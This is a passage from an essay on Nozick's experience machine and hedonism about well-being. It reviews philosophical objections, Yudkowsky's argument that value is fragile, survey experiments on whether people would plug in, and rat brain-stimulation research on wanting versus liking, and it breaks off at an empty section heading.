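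Other explanations are harder to set aside. A dislike of having wires in one's skull, or an irrational preference for the way things already are, could distort the judgement as well as the choice. Silverstein claims that happiness shapes people's desires, which could also explain the judgement if judgements about well-being reflect desires. He adds that aiming at happiness tends not to make people happy, so the desire for it weakens and hedonism comes to seem less plausible than it is. Crisp offers an evolutionary explanation, in which early humans who cared about honesty were harder to deceive, and those who cared about accomplishment became better hunters and won status and a larger share of the food.

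Bramble asks how these explanations are supposed to work. If evolution made the biologist want real achievements, why would that lead her to think they are good for other people too, including people who don't want them? He also asks which judgements about well-being we could still trust, since the judgement that pleasure is good for us is open to the same suspicion.

These questions weaken the rival explanations but don't rule them out, because people often assume that others would benefit from what they themselves want, for example when choosing presents. So the judgement about the machine is some evidence that reality makes a life better, but much weaker evidence than some textbooks implied when they presented it as a refutation of hedonism.

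Some hedonists accept the judgement and deny that it conflicts with their theory. Feldman describes a form of hedonism on which a pleasure adds more to a life if the person takes it in something true. If such pleasures count double, 60 units of pleasure in real discoveries are worth 120, more than 100 units of pleasure in imaginary ones. This gives the right answer about the machine, but it also allows two lives that feel exactly alike to differ in value, and many people were attracted to hedonism because it ruled that out.

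Another suggestion is that the experience machine kills you. It has to erase some memories to hide that you plugged in. Christopher Belshaw thinks it would have to change much more, because an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to rival Proust as a novelist would find it odd. If the person who wakes up in the machine is someone else, even a hedonist should refuse to plug in. Bramble answers that somebody could plug you in while you slept, so that you would have no decision to forget, and this still doesn't seem best for you. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler objection, which is that Nozick assumes in his story that the user survives.

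### What a refusal can establish

Writers have used the machine to support three different conclusions.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| People care about more than their own experience | At least one person whose refusal doesn't come from a concern about how her life will feel |
| Caring about more than experience can be rational | A refusal that involves no mistake and no incoherence |
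| Contact with reality makes a life better | A reason to trust the judgement that the machine's user is missing something good for her |

The first conclusion is the easiest to support. Discomfort at the thought of plugging in may explain some refusals, just as it keeps some people from going to the dentist. But to defend psychological hedonism, this discomfort has to explain every refusal, even by people who feel no distress and say they want to know what is true.

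The second conclusion doesn't depend on the third, because the biologist can coherently want to solve the salamander problem even if doing so adds nothing to her well-being. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI and ethics, makes a similar point about someone who wants to learn the history of Rome. If she is offered a more entertaining false history and a button that would make her believe it, she can decline because she wants to know what happened, without first establishing that knowing it will be good for her. But if the biologist refused the machine only because of a bias against the unfamiliar, and would change her mind once she noticed this, her refusal would rest on a mistake.

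Only the third conclusion threatens hedonism about well-being, and it needs the most support.

### Lives that feel the same

Nozick's experience machine offers more pleasure than real life. As Geist notes, someone could therefore think that reality is good in itself and still plug in, because the extra pleasure outweighs it. Several philosophers have tried to isolate the value of reality by comparing lives that feel exactly alike.

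Shelly Kagan imagines a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and that his colleagues and community respect him. In one version he is right, and in the other they have all been deceiving him for personal gain and he never finds out. Crisp compares two lives that both seem to include writing a great novel, making scientific discoveries, and showing courage, wit and love. One person really does these things, while the other only experiences doing them in a machine. Eden Lin uses a similar pair. Hedonism implies that the lives in each pair are equally good, but many people think the life without the illusion is better. Nobody has to imagine moving from one life to the other, so fear of the machine and attachment to one's present life have less influence on these judgments.

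Dan Weijers raised what he calls the freebie problem. Nobody should be completely certain that hedonism is true. If there is any chance that reality is worth having, and it costs no pleasure, one might as well take it. Geist sets this out in algebra. Let p be the probability that only experience matters, x the value of the experiences in either life, and y the extra value of living in the real world if hedonism is false. The life in the machine is worth x, and the expected value of the real life is

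x + (1 − p)y.

As long as y is positive and p is less than 1, the real life has the higher expected value. With x = 100, y = 10 and p = 0.99, its expected value is 100.1. A person who is 99% sure of hedonism should therefore choose the real life, and her choice is no evidence that hedonism is false. The same objection applies to anyone who would choose Ross's better-informed universe.

The objection works when people are asked which life they would choose, but Lin asks which life is better. Someone who is 99% sure of hedonism would choose the real life and still say that the two are almost certainly equally good. If someone instead says that the real life is clearly better, the small chance that hedonism is false doesn't explain why, unless she has confused which life is better with which she would choose. She could easily confuse them, especially if a survey doesn't let her answer that the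 lives are equally good.

Another solution is to make the real life less pleasant. If it contains c fewer units of pleasure, she should choose it only when (1 − p)y is greater than c. With y = 10 and c = 5, she should choose it only if she thinks hedonism is less than 50% likely. But her choice still depends on how much she thinks reality would be worth if hedonism were false, as well as on how likely she thinks hedonism is. If she thinks reality would be worth 1,000 units, she should choose the real life even when she is 99% sure that reality is worth nothing.

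Moral judgements may also affect our responses to these cases. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer point out that the person in Crisp's real life gives the world a novel and some discoveries, while the person in the machine gives it nothing. We may admire the first life more, or think it does more good, and mistake this for the judgement that it is better for the person who lives it. In Kagan's case, anger at the people who deceive the businessman could have the same effect. So could a sense of duty in Nozick's original case, since readers who are told to forget their duties to their families may not do so.

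We can remove some of these moral differences. Suppose the biologist works out how limbs regrow on the last evening of her life, tells nobody, and dies happy that night. A fire destroys her notes. In a second version, everything feels the same to her, but a faulty instrument has misled her and her theory is false. Neither life has helped anyone, and nobody has behaved badly. If the first life still seems better for her, the reason can't be that she contributed more to the world. But the difference may seem smaller than it did in Crisp's example, which suggests that moral admiration partly explained our judgment there.

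Bramble doubts that these comparisons improve on Nozick's experience machine. He finds it much more plausible that two lives that feel the same are equally good than that someone would be best off plugging into the machine halfway through life. So philosophers who hoped that comparing lives that feel the same would make the case against hedonism clearer can't assume that everyone will share their reaction.

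### Alone, mistaken or simulated

"Contact with reality" covers several things that the original machine removes all at once. Carlsmith separates them by asking whether the user is alone and how much she is wrong about, including what happens inside the simulation. Both questions are separate from whether her surroundings are simulated.

| Case | Are there other people? | Is she right about what matters to her? | Are her surroundings physical? |
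|---|---|---|---|
| She shares a simulated town with real friends and knows it is simulated | Yes | Yes | No |
| She solves mathematical puzzles on a simulated beach and knows where she is | No | Yes | No |
| The people around her pretend to love her | Yes | No | Yes |
| She enters Nozick's machine | No | No | No |

The simulated town seems the least objectionable of these cases. Her friends there know and care about her, and she is right when she thinks they are pleased to see her. She can even make discoveries about the town's simulated animals if they follow consistent laws, although she can't learn from them how real salamanders regrow their limbs. The beach is lonely, but her proofs are correct. The pretended love takes place entirely in the physical world, but it still seems a bad thing to discover about one's life.

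So false belief and the absence of other people probably explain much more of the resistance to Nozick's machine than simulation does. Carlsmith illustrates the problem of false belief with a physicist whose machine gives her data that are false even by the standards of the simulation, and also makes her reason badly. She keeps feeling thrills of insight, but her theory makes no sense. Her errors differ from a mistake about how many socks she owns, because the point of her work is to find out what is true.

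An agent can care about some of these things and not others. The biologist might accept a simulated town to live among her friends, but refuse the solitary beach. Someone else might be content on the beach as long as the mathematics was sound.

### A pill for the joy of discovery

Greg Stock's pills, which Yudkowsky said he would never take, remove even more distractions. A scientist who took one would stay in the physical world and could keep her friends. She would lose only the work and its results.

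In the essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky uses the exchange to argue against reducing all value to happiness. Such a reduction requires happiness to be the only consequence that matters, not just a factor in most decisions or even the most important consequence of every decision. He adds that if people wanted only a warm glow for themselves, it would be hard to explain how they could care about anyone else's happiness except as a means to that glow. This argument doesn't rule out a hedonism that values everyone's pleasure, so the case against that view has to rest on the pills.

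Yudkowsky doesn't think that a discovery has value without anyone to appreciate it. He says he wouldn't value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody would ever see them. In his view, a discovery has its full value only if somebody really makes it and takes joy in it, so the pill would give him the joy he wants without the real discovery. This view is close to what Socrates and Protarchus agreed about the mixed life.

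He values freedom in the same way. If someone powerful secretly arranged people's lives for them, he would think less of the result even if those people never found out and felt no different. His final values include art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship, and he sees no need to reduce them to anything else.

His refusal is a clear example of wanting more than pleasure after considering the alternative. It can't show that Stock was wrong to want the pills, because a scientist who does science for the thrill, and would be just as happy to get it from skiing, loses nothing by taking a pill.

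### When one missing part ruins the whole

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that even if several things are good in themselves, losing just one of them could destroy nearly all the value of the future, rather than make it only somewhat worse. He gives three examples.

- Minds that lack boredom find one excellent experience and repeat it for ever.
- Minds that want the feelings people enjoy, but not what those feelings are about, keep feeling that they have made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either.
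- Machines without consciousness make real discoveries, and nobody is there to enjoy them.

In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of the most important human qualities.

The parts of a good future may multiply instead of adding up. Suppose pleasure, discovery and variety each score 8 out of 10. Adding the scores gives 24, and losing variety altogether reduces the total to 16. Multiplying them gives 512, and losing variety reduces the product to 0. Small losses still aren't disastrous when we multiply. If variety falls from 8 to 7, the product falls by one eighth, to 448.

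Carlsmith reports a related objection from Katja Grace, an AI researcher. She argues that Yudkowsky's examples are very specific ways for values to differ slightly from ours. Removing all consciousness, or all contact with reality, is an unusually large loss, even if a single change causes it. Such examples don't show that a future would be worthless if its inhabitants were a little less easily bored than we are.

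Yudkowsky sometimes makes the stronger claim that even small errors in a description of worthwhile happiness would quickly destroy its value. Carlsmith suggests an argument for this. Two standards that rank ordinary options similarly can rank extreme ones very differently. Among wild fruits, the sweetest may often be the most nourishing, but a factory that could make any food and was designed only to maximize sweetness would produce syrup. A powerful agent, such as an advanced AI, that maximized a slightly wrong standard might likewise produce something we would find worthless. But as Carlsmith says, this argument needs a fuller account of when and why the two standards diverge. It also assumes that something will maximize a single standard to that extreme.

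The stronger claim, that small differences in values are disastrous, has an awkward consequence for people too. Carlsmith has friends who think that endlessly repeated bliss, or a happy life in an experience machine, would be perfectly good. If the claim is true, these friends would ruin the future by Yudkowsky's standards, and two hedonists who disagreed slightly about the best pleasure would each ruin it by the other's standards.

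Even if most possible futures are bad, people needn't end up with one of them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares a very good future to an aeroplane. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim at flight.

Fragility is also less plausible for a single life. A scientist who was too depressed to enjoy solving the salamander problem would have missed a great deal, but most people would still think she had achieved something. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that both parts are necessary for full value. He argues that human beings have good reason, by their own standards, not to want the future that an agent that wants only paperclips would produce, but he does not claim that minds with simpler aims are irrational. He expects such an agent to keep choosing whatever produces the most paperclips, however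 intelligent it becomes.

### Does a list need an explanation?

A hedonist can explain why friendship, music and discovery are all good by saying they are all pleasant. Someone who lists them as separate goods seems to have no explanation. She also has to say why the list includes them but not sorting buttons.

Kraut thinks a theory of well-being can leave its list of goods open. A theory that well-being consists only in reading good novels would be far too narrow, but the lack of a complete list of good novels wouldn't be a further fault, since people keep writing them. We need a rough standard and enough experience to apply it. Kraut agrees that a theory is better if it explains a wide range of good lives with a few features. He rejects hedonism because he thinks pleasure alone can't explain what is valuable in art, philosophy or bringing up children. Even if every good experience includes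 some pleasure, that doesn't make pleasure the only good thing in it, just as a dinner that always contains spices doesn't taste good because of the spices alone.

The hedonist's explanation also comes to an end. If asked why pleasure is good, she can tell us to attend to what it is like, but she can't derive its goodness from any further good. Someone who lists knowledge and friendship as basic goods stops in the same way for each of them. A theory with one basic good is simpler, which counts in its favour if it fits our judgements about cases equally well. The thought experiments are supposed to test whether it does.

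Some lists of goods are more unified than they seem. Knowledge, friendship and achievement all require a person's beliefs to match the world in some way. Her theory has to be true, her friend has to care about her, and her work has to succeed. That would explain why a single machine can take away all three. But it doesn't explain why pleasure is good, or why these matches matter more than a correct belief about the number of socks in a drawer.

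The thought experiments can also help to rule things out of the list of goods. We can imagine two equally pleasant lives a woman might have, one with ten thousand more buttons sorted than the other. Hardly anyone would think the extra sorting made her life better, unless it served some purpose or took some skill. The list therefore isn't arbitrary, though it is only as reliable as these judgements.

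The biologist doesn't need a finished theory to want several things. She can care about her friends and about salamanders without knowing what the two have in common, much as she can enjoy food and sailing without having considered whether the two pleasures feel alike.

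## What people say they would choose

Nozick expected most people to refuse the experience machine, but he didn't run a survey. Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, later gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year students for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), and 66 of them (84%) said they would rather live in reality. Hindriks and Douven tested a shorter version in *Nozick's experience machine* (2018), and 71% of the people who read it refused, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

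Most people say they would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine, as he predicted. Philosophers now disagree about why, which matters because a refusal counts against hedonism only if it comes from caring about something other than pleasure.

Weijers asked the students to explain their answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34% of those who chose reality ignored part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might not work. Weijers thought another 10% had overactive imaginations, because they called the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia describes this judgment as partly unfair, since the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's reasons for staying out.

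These mistakes don't explain why most students refused. If we leave out the third of refusers who ignored part of the story, about 44 refusals and 13 acceptances remain, so 77% still refused. This correction is rough because some of the students who accepted may have misread the story too, and because, as Weijers notes, people's stated reasons may not be their real ones.

A survey could instead ask directly whether something can affect how well your life goes if you never experience its effects. Weijers has asked people without philosophical training questions like this. They answer confidently, but often contradict themselves when he asks about a particular case, such as an insult they never find out about.

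### Status quo bias

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar, at random, for filling in a survey. They could then swap it for the other at no cost. Because the gifts were random, about half the students should have received the one they liked less, but only about 10% swapped.

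People refuse the experience machine partly because they give a loss about twice as much weight as an equal gain. Suppose someone values the machine's extra pleasure at 10 and contact with reality at 6. She would enter if she weighed gains and losses equally, but if she counts losses double, she refuses, because she would gain 10 and lose 12. She values the extra pleasure more than contact with reality, though her refusal makes it look the other way around.

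The bias can also lead people to choose the machine even when they value reality more. Suppose someone else values reality at 10 and the extra pleasure at 6, and learns that she has been in a machine all along. She would stay, because leaving would gain her 10 and, with losses counted double, lose her 12. A person who counts losses this way makes the same choice from both starting points only if she values one of the two goods at least twice as much as the other.

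In 1994, Adam Kolber proposed a reversed version of Nozick's case, in which you are already in an experience machine and must decide whether to leave. If people refuse Nozick's offer because they value reality, most should want to leave, but many should want to stay if they refuse because they prefer whatever they already have.

### Would you leave?

Felipe De Brigard published the first well-known test of the reversed case in 2010. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that he questioned undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. Bradfield Ross (2022), in *A Response to The Experience Machine*, quotes the story they read. In it, a Mr Smith tells you that scientists plugged your brain into an experience machine by mistake, and that a program designed to please you has produced everything you have ever experienced. You can stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to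 your real life.

De Brigard wrote three versions, which differed in what Mr Smith said about that real life.

- He said nothing about it, and 54% of the students chose reality.
- He said you were a prisoner in a maximum security prison, and 13% chose reality.
- He said you were a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco, and 50% chose reality.

The 13% figure comes only from the prison version of the reversed machine, where Weijers reports that three of 24 students chose reality. When the students knew nothing about life outside, a small majority chose to leave. Writers often quote the 13% as though it were the result for the reversed machine in general, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does so without mentioning the prison.

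De Brigard was struck that the life in Monaco attracted no more students than an unknown one. He concluded that people value the life they are used to, even if it is virtual. But Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, reports that each group had 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student. In a further study, De Brigard added that life outside was "not at all like" the life the students knew, and 59% stayed, compared with 46% in the first study when they were told nothing about life outside. The increase fits his explanation, but with small groups a difference of this size could be due to chance.

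Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, raises a further problem with using the reversed case to correct for status quo bias. The reversed case makes the machine the status quo, so the bias now favours staying. If so, more than half the students who knew nothing about the life outside left despite the bias. However, nobody had told them they would lose any pleasure by leaving, so they may have thought reality would be just as enjoyable.

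Basil Smith argued in 2011 that some apparent status quo bias may be reasonable. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, summarises Smith's view as a rational preference for holding on to things of value, such as people and places. Someone who refuses Nozick's machine keeps her friends and her home, whereas someone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone she has ever known. Those people turn out to be simulations, but a student imagining the scenario may still think of them as family.

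### Choosing for Boris

Weijers tried to design a choice in which neither life was the status quo. He asked students about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his worst in reality. Boris must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to say which choice was best for Boris, ignoring his family and friends.

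About 55% chose the machine, compared with the 16% who chose it for themselves in Nozick's version. In a 2018 talk, Weijers divided a gap of about 40 percentage points into three parts.

- Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story accounted for 16 points.
- Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself accounted for 12.
- Giving the stranger a past divided between reality and the machine accounted for another 12.

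Choosing for a stranger may also weaken status quo bias, because the student isn't giving up her own life. Even so, the bias seems to explain at most about 24 of the 40 points. An earlier run in 2011 gave a similar result for the divided past. Without it, about 48% of 93 students thought Boris should connect, and with it about 60% of 124 did.

Choosing the machine for Boris does not show that a student is a hedonist. Boris's life there would be far more pleasant, and Cosker-Rowland points out that the extra pleasure could outweigh whatever value the student puts on reality. De Brigard's results fit this explanation. Most of his students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison, but only half did when it was a life in Monaco.

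Cosker-Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of these, 73 (90%) chose reality for him and eight chose the machine. Explanations from seven of the eight showed that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The study didn't let any of the 81 answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this severely undermines the study. Cosker-Rowland replies that everyone had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most of them said that reality matters in itself. Cosker-Rowland adds that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two options.

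The written explanations are good evidence, although people who have just been made to choose may look for ways to justify their choice. The argument about an even split is weaker because of the freebie problem, which gives even someone who is nearly sure that hedonism is true a reason to pick reality for Boris. The study therefore suggests that most people value reality somewhat, but it can't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

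### Pills and absent friends

Hindriks and Douven also offered people a pill that would give them the pleasure without the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 53% accepted the pill, compared with 29% for the machine. Some of the difference may be because pills are more familiar than tanks and electrodes. But a person who takes the pill also still perceives the world as it is, and can see her friends and do her job. If people refuse the machine because it cuts them off from the world, more of them should accept the pill, so the difference is not evidence against Nozick.

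Nearly half still didn't choose the pill, and losing contact with the world can't be the reason. The encyclopedia suggests that the pill instead makes people choose between pleasure and feelings that suit what is happening. Some people may also dislike drugs.

In later surveys, Weijers examined how much of the resistance to the machine comes from attachment to other people. In the first, described in his 2018 talk, 140 Americans on Mechanical Turk considered permanently entering a machine that serves one person. It would give them far more enjoyable experiences, no illness, and enhanced versions of their favourite people. He asked what would be best for them, ignoring the effect on others, and 42% said they should accept.

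In the other survey, 101 people read the same story with the added detail that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would have no further contact with them. This time 68% said they should accept.

Weijers concludes that reality matters less to people than other people do. That seems right for many of those he asked, but it doesn't make them hedonists. A person who stays out of the machine keeps her real friends in the first story, but in the second they are gone whatever she does, so someone who stayed out for their sake no longer has that reason. People who cared only about familiar company, real or simulated, would accept the machine in both stories, because it provides that company in both.

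The higher figure may also have a simpler cause, since people may suspect that an offer is good if everyone they trust has accepted it. Weijers presented both surveys in conference slides, which usually receive less scrutiny than journal articles.

He also looked for traits that distinguish people who would accept. In the first survey, these people tended to be more interested in virtual reality, to have felt more depressed in the past week, and to score higher on a measure of closed-mindedness. He acknowledges on the slides that he tested many traits without correcting for their number, so chance may explain some of these results. Neither depression nor interest in virtual reality reliably predicted the answers in the second survey. A real link with depression would not be surprising, since a person who feels miserable has more pleasure to gain and less to lose.

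In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) offers risk aversion, in addition to status quo bias, as an explanation for why people refuse the machine. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. But Second Life users can meet one another, so their experience is better evidence about simulated places than about a machine that leaves its user alone.

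### What philosophers say

In 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed philosophers and asked "Experience machine (would you enter?)". Of the 1,642 answers in its *Survey Results*, 13.3% were yes or leaned towards yes, 76.9% were no or leaned towards no, and 9.8% were something else.

Bourget and Chalmers, the survey's editors, say in *Editors' thoughts* that perhaps they should have asked whether it is rational to enter the machine, though they note that Nozick himself asked what people would do. They also left respondents to fill in the details of the machine, so a philosopher who said no may have been thinking of her children, or of a machine that lets her out every two years.

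In the same survey, 44.9% of 1,113 philosophers said they would choose immortality and 41.3% said they would not. A person whose only final aim was to stay alive would choose it even if it meant endless old age or boredom, which some of those who refused may have pictured. So if the refusals are sincere, staying alive is not the only final aim of the philosophers who refused.

Some philosophers think their own answers should count for more than those of students or online workers, because philosophers have more practice at following a thought experiment's instructions. Guido Löhr tested this in 2018 by giving several versions of the experience machine to philosophers and to other people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others ignored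 part of the story or added to it. One philosopher, for example, wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son".

The encyclopedia adds that philosophers may have their own bias, because textbooks have long taught them that one should refuse the machine. It also argues that, since we value equality, anyone who claims a privileged status has to justify it. That is a poor argument, because whether training improves a judgement is a matter of fact, and we don't settle such questions by valuing equality, just as we don't settle mathematical ones by giving everyone an equal vote. Löhr's results are a better reason to doubt philosophers' privileged status, because they suggest that philosophers are no better than other people at imagining the machine as described, although they may still be better at working out what follows from a judgement about it.

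### The answers compared

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | 79 first-year students | Would you enter Nozick's machine? | 84% chose reality | About a third of refusers ignored part of the story |
| De Brigard | 24 students for each version | Would you leave a machine you were already in? | 54% chose an unknown reality, 50% Monaco and 13% prison | Very small groups, and leaving means losing everyone you know |
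| Weijers | 77 first-year students | Which life is best for Boris? | 55% chose the machine | The machine life is much more pleasant |
| Cosker-Rowland | 81 online workers | Which life is best for Boris if both are equally happy? | 90% chose reality | Nobody could answer that the lives were equally good |
| Hindriks and Douven | Survey participants | Would you accept a machine, or a pill? | 29% accepted the machine and 53% the pill | The pill doesn't cut anyone off from the world |
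| Weijers | 140 and 101 online workers | Should you accept a machine of your own? | 42% said yes, and 68% if family and friends had done so | Conference slides, and the friends' choice may make the offer look better |
| PhilPapers | 1,642 philosophers | Would you enter? | 13% said yes and 77% no | Readers had to fill in the details |

In every survey except Cosker-Rowland's, a sizeable minority disagreed with the majority, and in some versions most people chose the machine. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, use results like these to challenge two premises of the argument from the machine. One is that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality when they set aside their responsibilities to others. The other is that the best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake.

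Their case against the first premise is strong, because the vast majority shrinks or disappears when the story changes. Their case against the second is weaker. Status quo bias may explain why some people change their answer when the starting point changes, but it doesn't explain why others choose reality even when the status quo is the machine. The three students who chose prison would have given up both comfort and the only life they knew. A psychological hedonist could say the students expected to feel worse if they stayed, but they had no reason to expect this, because they would have forgotten Mr Smith's visit. Perhaps they chose prison only because the choice was hypothetical.

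Smith argued that people filling in a survey can't put themselves in the position of someone who really faces the choice. This objection applies to all the surveys. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that calm people may be better judges of what is valuable. Both can be right, because a survey may be a good way to find out what people value on reflection even if it poorly predicts what they would do.

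The studies sampled students and online workers from a few English-speaking countries. These answers are enough to challenge philosophers who claimed that nearly everyone reacts as they do, but not to show what people in general want.

### Why a majority can't decide what is rational

Suppose the biologist would refuse to enter the machine and would also refuse to leave it if she had grown up inside. Like Maurice with his holidays, she can be consistent by treating staying in the life she knows as different from moving to a similar one, if she really cares about that difference. Her refusals would then show more attachment to her own life than to reality. But if she cares only about pleasure and reality, and would agree on reflection that her starting point is irrelevant, at least one refusal is a mistake by her own standards.

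Counting survey answers can't show whether people refused because of a bias. In Weijers's 2012 experiment, each student answered only one version, so the results show that the starting point affects a group's answers, but not that any particular student was inconsistent. To find out whether someone's refusal rests on a bias, we would have to explain the bias to her and see whether she changes her mind.

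The wording that Bourget and Chalmers suggest wouldn't help much either. If PhilPapers had asked whether it is rational to enter, we would have learned what philosophers believe about rationality, but not whether their reasons were good. If 99% of people chose the machine, a biologist who understood the offer and still wanted to know how limbs regrow would be unusual, but that alone wouldn't make her irrational. The same is true of the 220 or so philosophers who lean towards entering. Some of them may understand the offer as well as the majority who disagree with them, and care more about how their lives feel.

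## Brain stimulation in animals and patients

People who answer surveys only imagine the experience machine. Since the 1950s, researchers have put electrodes into the brains of animals and some patients and let them switch on the current by pressing a button. Many pressed it thousands of times, and some rats did so instead of eating. These results alone do not show that every creature offered direct reward will take it, but they may be a reason to doubt people who say in surveys that they would refuse.

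### Fifteen rats and a lever

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect by accident at McGill University in Montreal, when a rat with an electrode in its brain kept going back to the place where it had received a pulse of current. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022), X-rays suggested that the electrode's tip lay in or near the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain, but nobody definitively verified this.

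Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then tested 15 rats, with electrodes in various parts of the brain. Pressing a lever sent current through the electrode. Each day, a rat had three hours with the current available and then half an hour without it. The researchers divided the time into 30-second periods and counted those in which the rat responded at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* lists the results by site, including these:

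| Electrode site | Rats | Periods with a response, current on | Periods with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

In the half-hour without current, which served as a control, rats with septal electrodes mostly stopped pressing, so they weren't pressing just because the lever was there. Results from the other sites show that the effect depends on where the current is applied. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate pressed only when the current was off, which suggests that they disliked it. But with so few rats at each site, the percentages are only a rough guide.

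In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reported how often rats pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains with electric current. Without any reward, a rat pressed about 25 times in its first hour, because the pedal was under the only opening it could look out of, and five times an hour or less after that. With rewarding current, it pressed at least 200 times an hour. Rates often reached 5,000 an hour when the electrode was in the back of the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain. The highest rate was 7,000, in part of the midbrain. But when Olds sampled 76 sites more or less at random, rats sought stimulation at only 36, avoided it at 11, and didn't change their behaviour at the other 29.

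Olds wondered whether the rats pressed only from some compulsion that took hold in a small box, so he made them run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run each day, before they had received any current, took over 100 seconds on the first day, about 50 on the second, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth. They had evidently remembered the reward and gone looking for it. In another test, well-fed rats reached the pedal by crossing a floor that gave them painful shocks, and they tolerated stronger shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would tolerate for a meal.

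### Stimulation or food

How long a rat kept pressing depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times when it had one hour a day and only about 1,000 times when it had the whole day, so it seems to have become satiated.

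The best-known story about these experiments, that rats pressed the lever until they starved, comes largely from Routtenberg and Lindy's *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (1965). Retellings usually leave out the conditions. The rats could get food for only one hour a day, by pressing a lever, and the experimenters then added a second lever that delivered brain stimulation during the same hour. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent the hour on stimulation and starved, while rats with septal electrodes kept pressing for food. Spies reported in *Food versus intracranial self-stimulation reinforcement in food-deprived rats* (1965) that rats already short of food also preferred stimulation.

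Rats do much better when they have food all day. In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation* (1964), Valenstein and Beer found that rats with food, water and stimulation always available pressed the lever a lot but still ate enough to keep up their weight. *Dopamine and Beyond* (2022) describes rats as pursuing stimulation in preference to food and water. This is true when they choose directly between them, but it doesn't mean that a rat with a lever will normally starve.

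Even the rats that starved had not weighed pleasure against survival, because a rat doesn't know that an hour without food today will leave it too weak next week. Their behaviour shows that they were drawn more strongly to the current than to food at that moment, which is some evidence against the idea that every animal puts survival first. But it doesn't show what an agent would choose if she understood that she would die.

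### Wanting and liking

Norgren's *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (2015) credits Olds and Milner with locating pleasure in the brain. But lever pressing measures only how much an animal will work for something. Many researchers assumed that the rats pressed the lever because the current felt wonderful, and by the 1980s the leading theory was that the chemical dopamine produced this pleasure.

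Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, helped overturn that theory. They distinguish "wanting", the pull that a reward or a sign of it exerts, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because this pull can differ from what a person consciously desires. Experimenters measure "wanting" by how hard an animal works for a reward, how much it consumes, or how strongly it approaches a signal of the reward. They measure "liking" by watching the animal's face. Rats, apes and human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

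*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments that destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that matter most for reward. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when someone put sugar water into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats did, and they could still learn to dislike the taste. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who also lose dopamine, give normal ratings to the taste of chocolate milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about rewards in general.

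Raising dopamine increases wanting but doesn't change liking. Rats with extra activity in the dopamine system work harder for food and eat more, but their faces don't show more enjoyment.

People can also work for a drug without noticing any pleasure from it, or even any desire for it. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They pressed the cocaine button more, though they said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally.

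A rat might therefore press a lever thousands of times without getting great pleasure from it. Each pulse may make the lever more attractive, so the rat presses again and gets another pulse, which renews the attraction. This would also explain a result that we would not expect if the current felt like a satisfying meal. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that every rat whose electrode made it eat also pressed at a high rate for the same current. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein turned on electrodes of this kind while rats tasted sugar water. The rats ate more when the current was on, but their faces showed no more liking than before.

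### Where the theory stands

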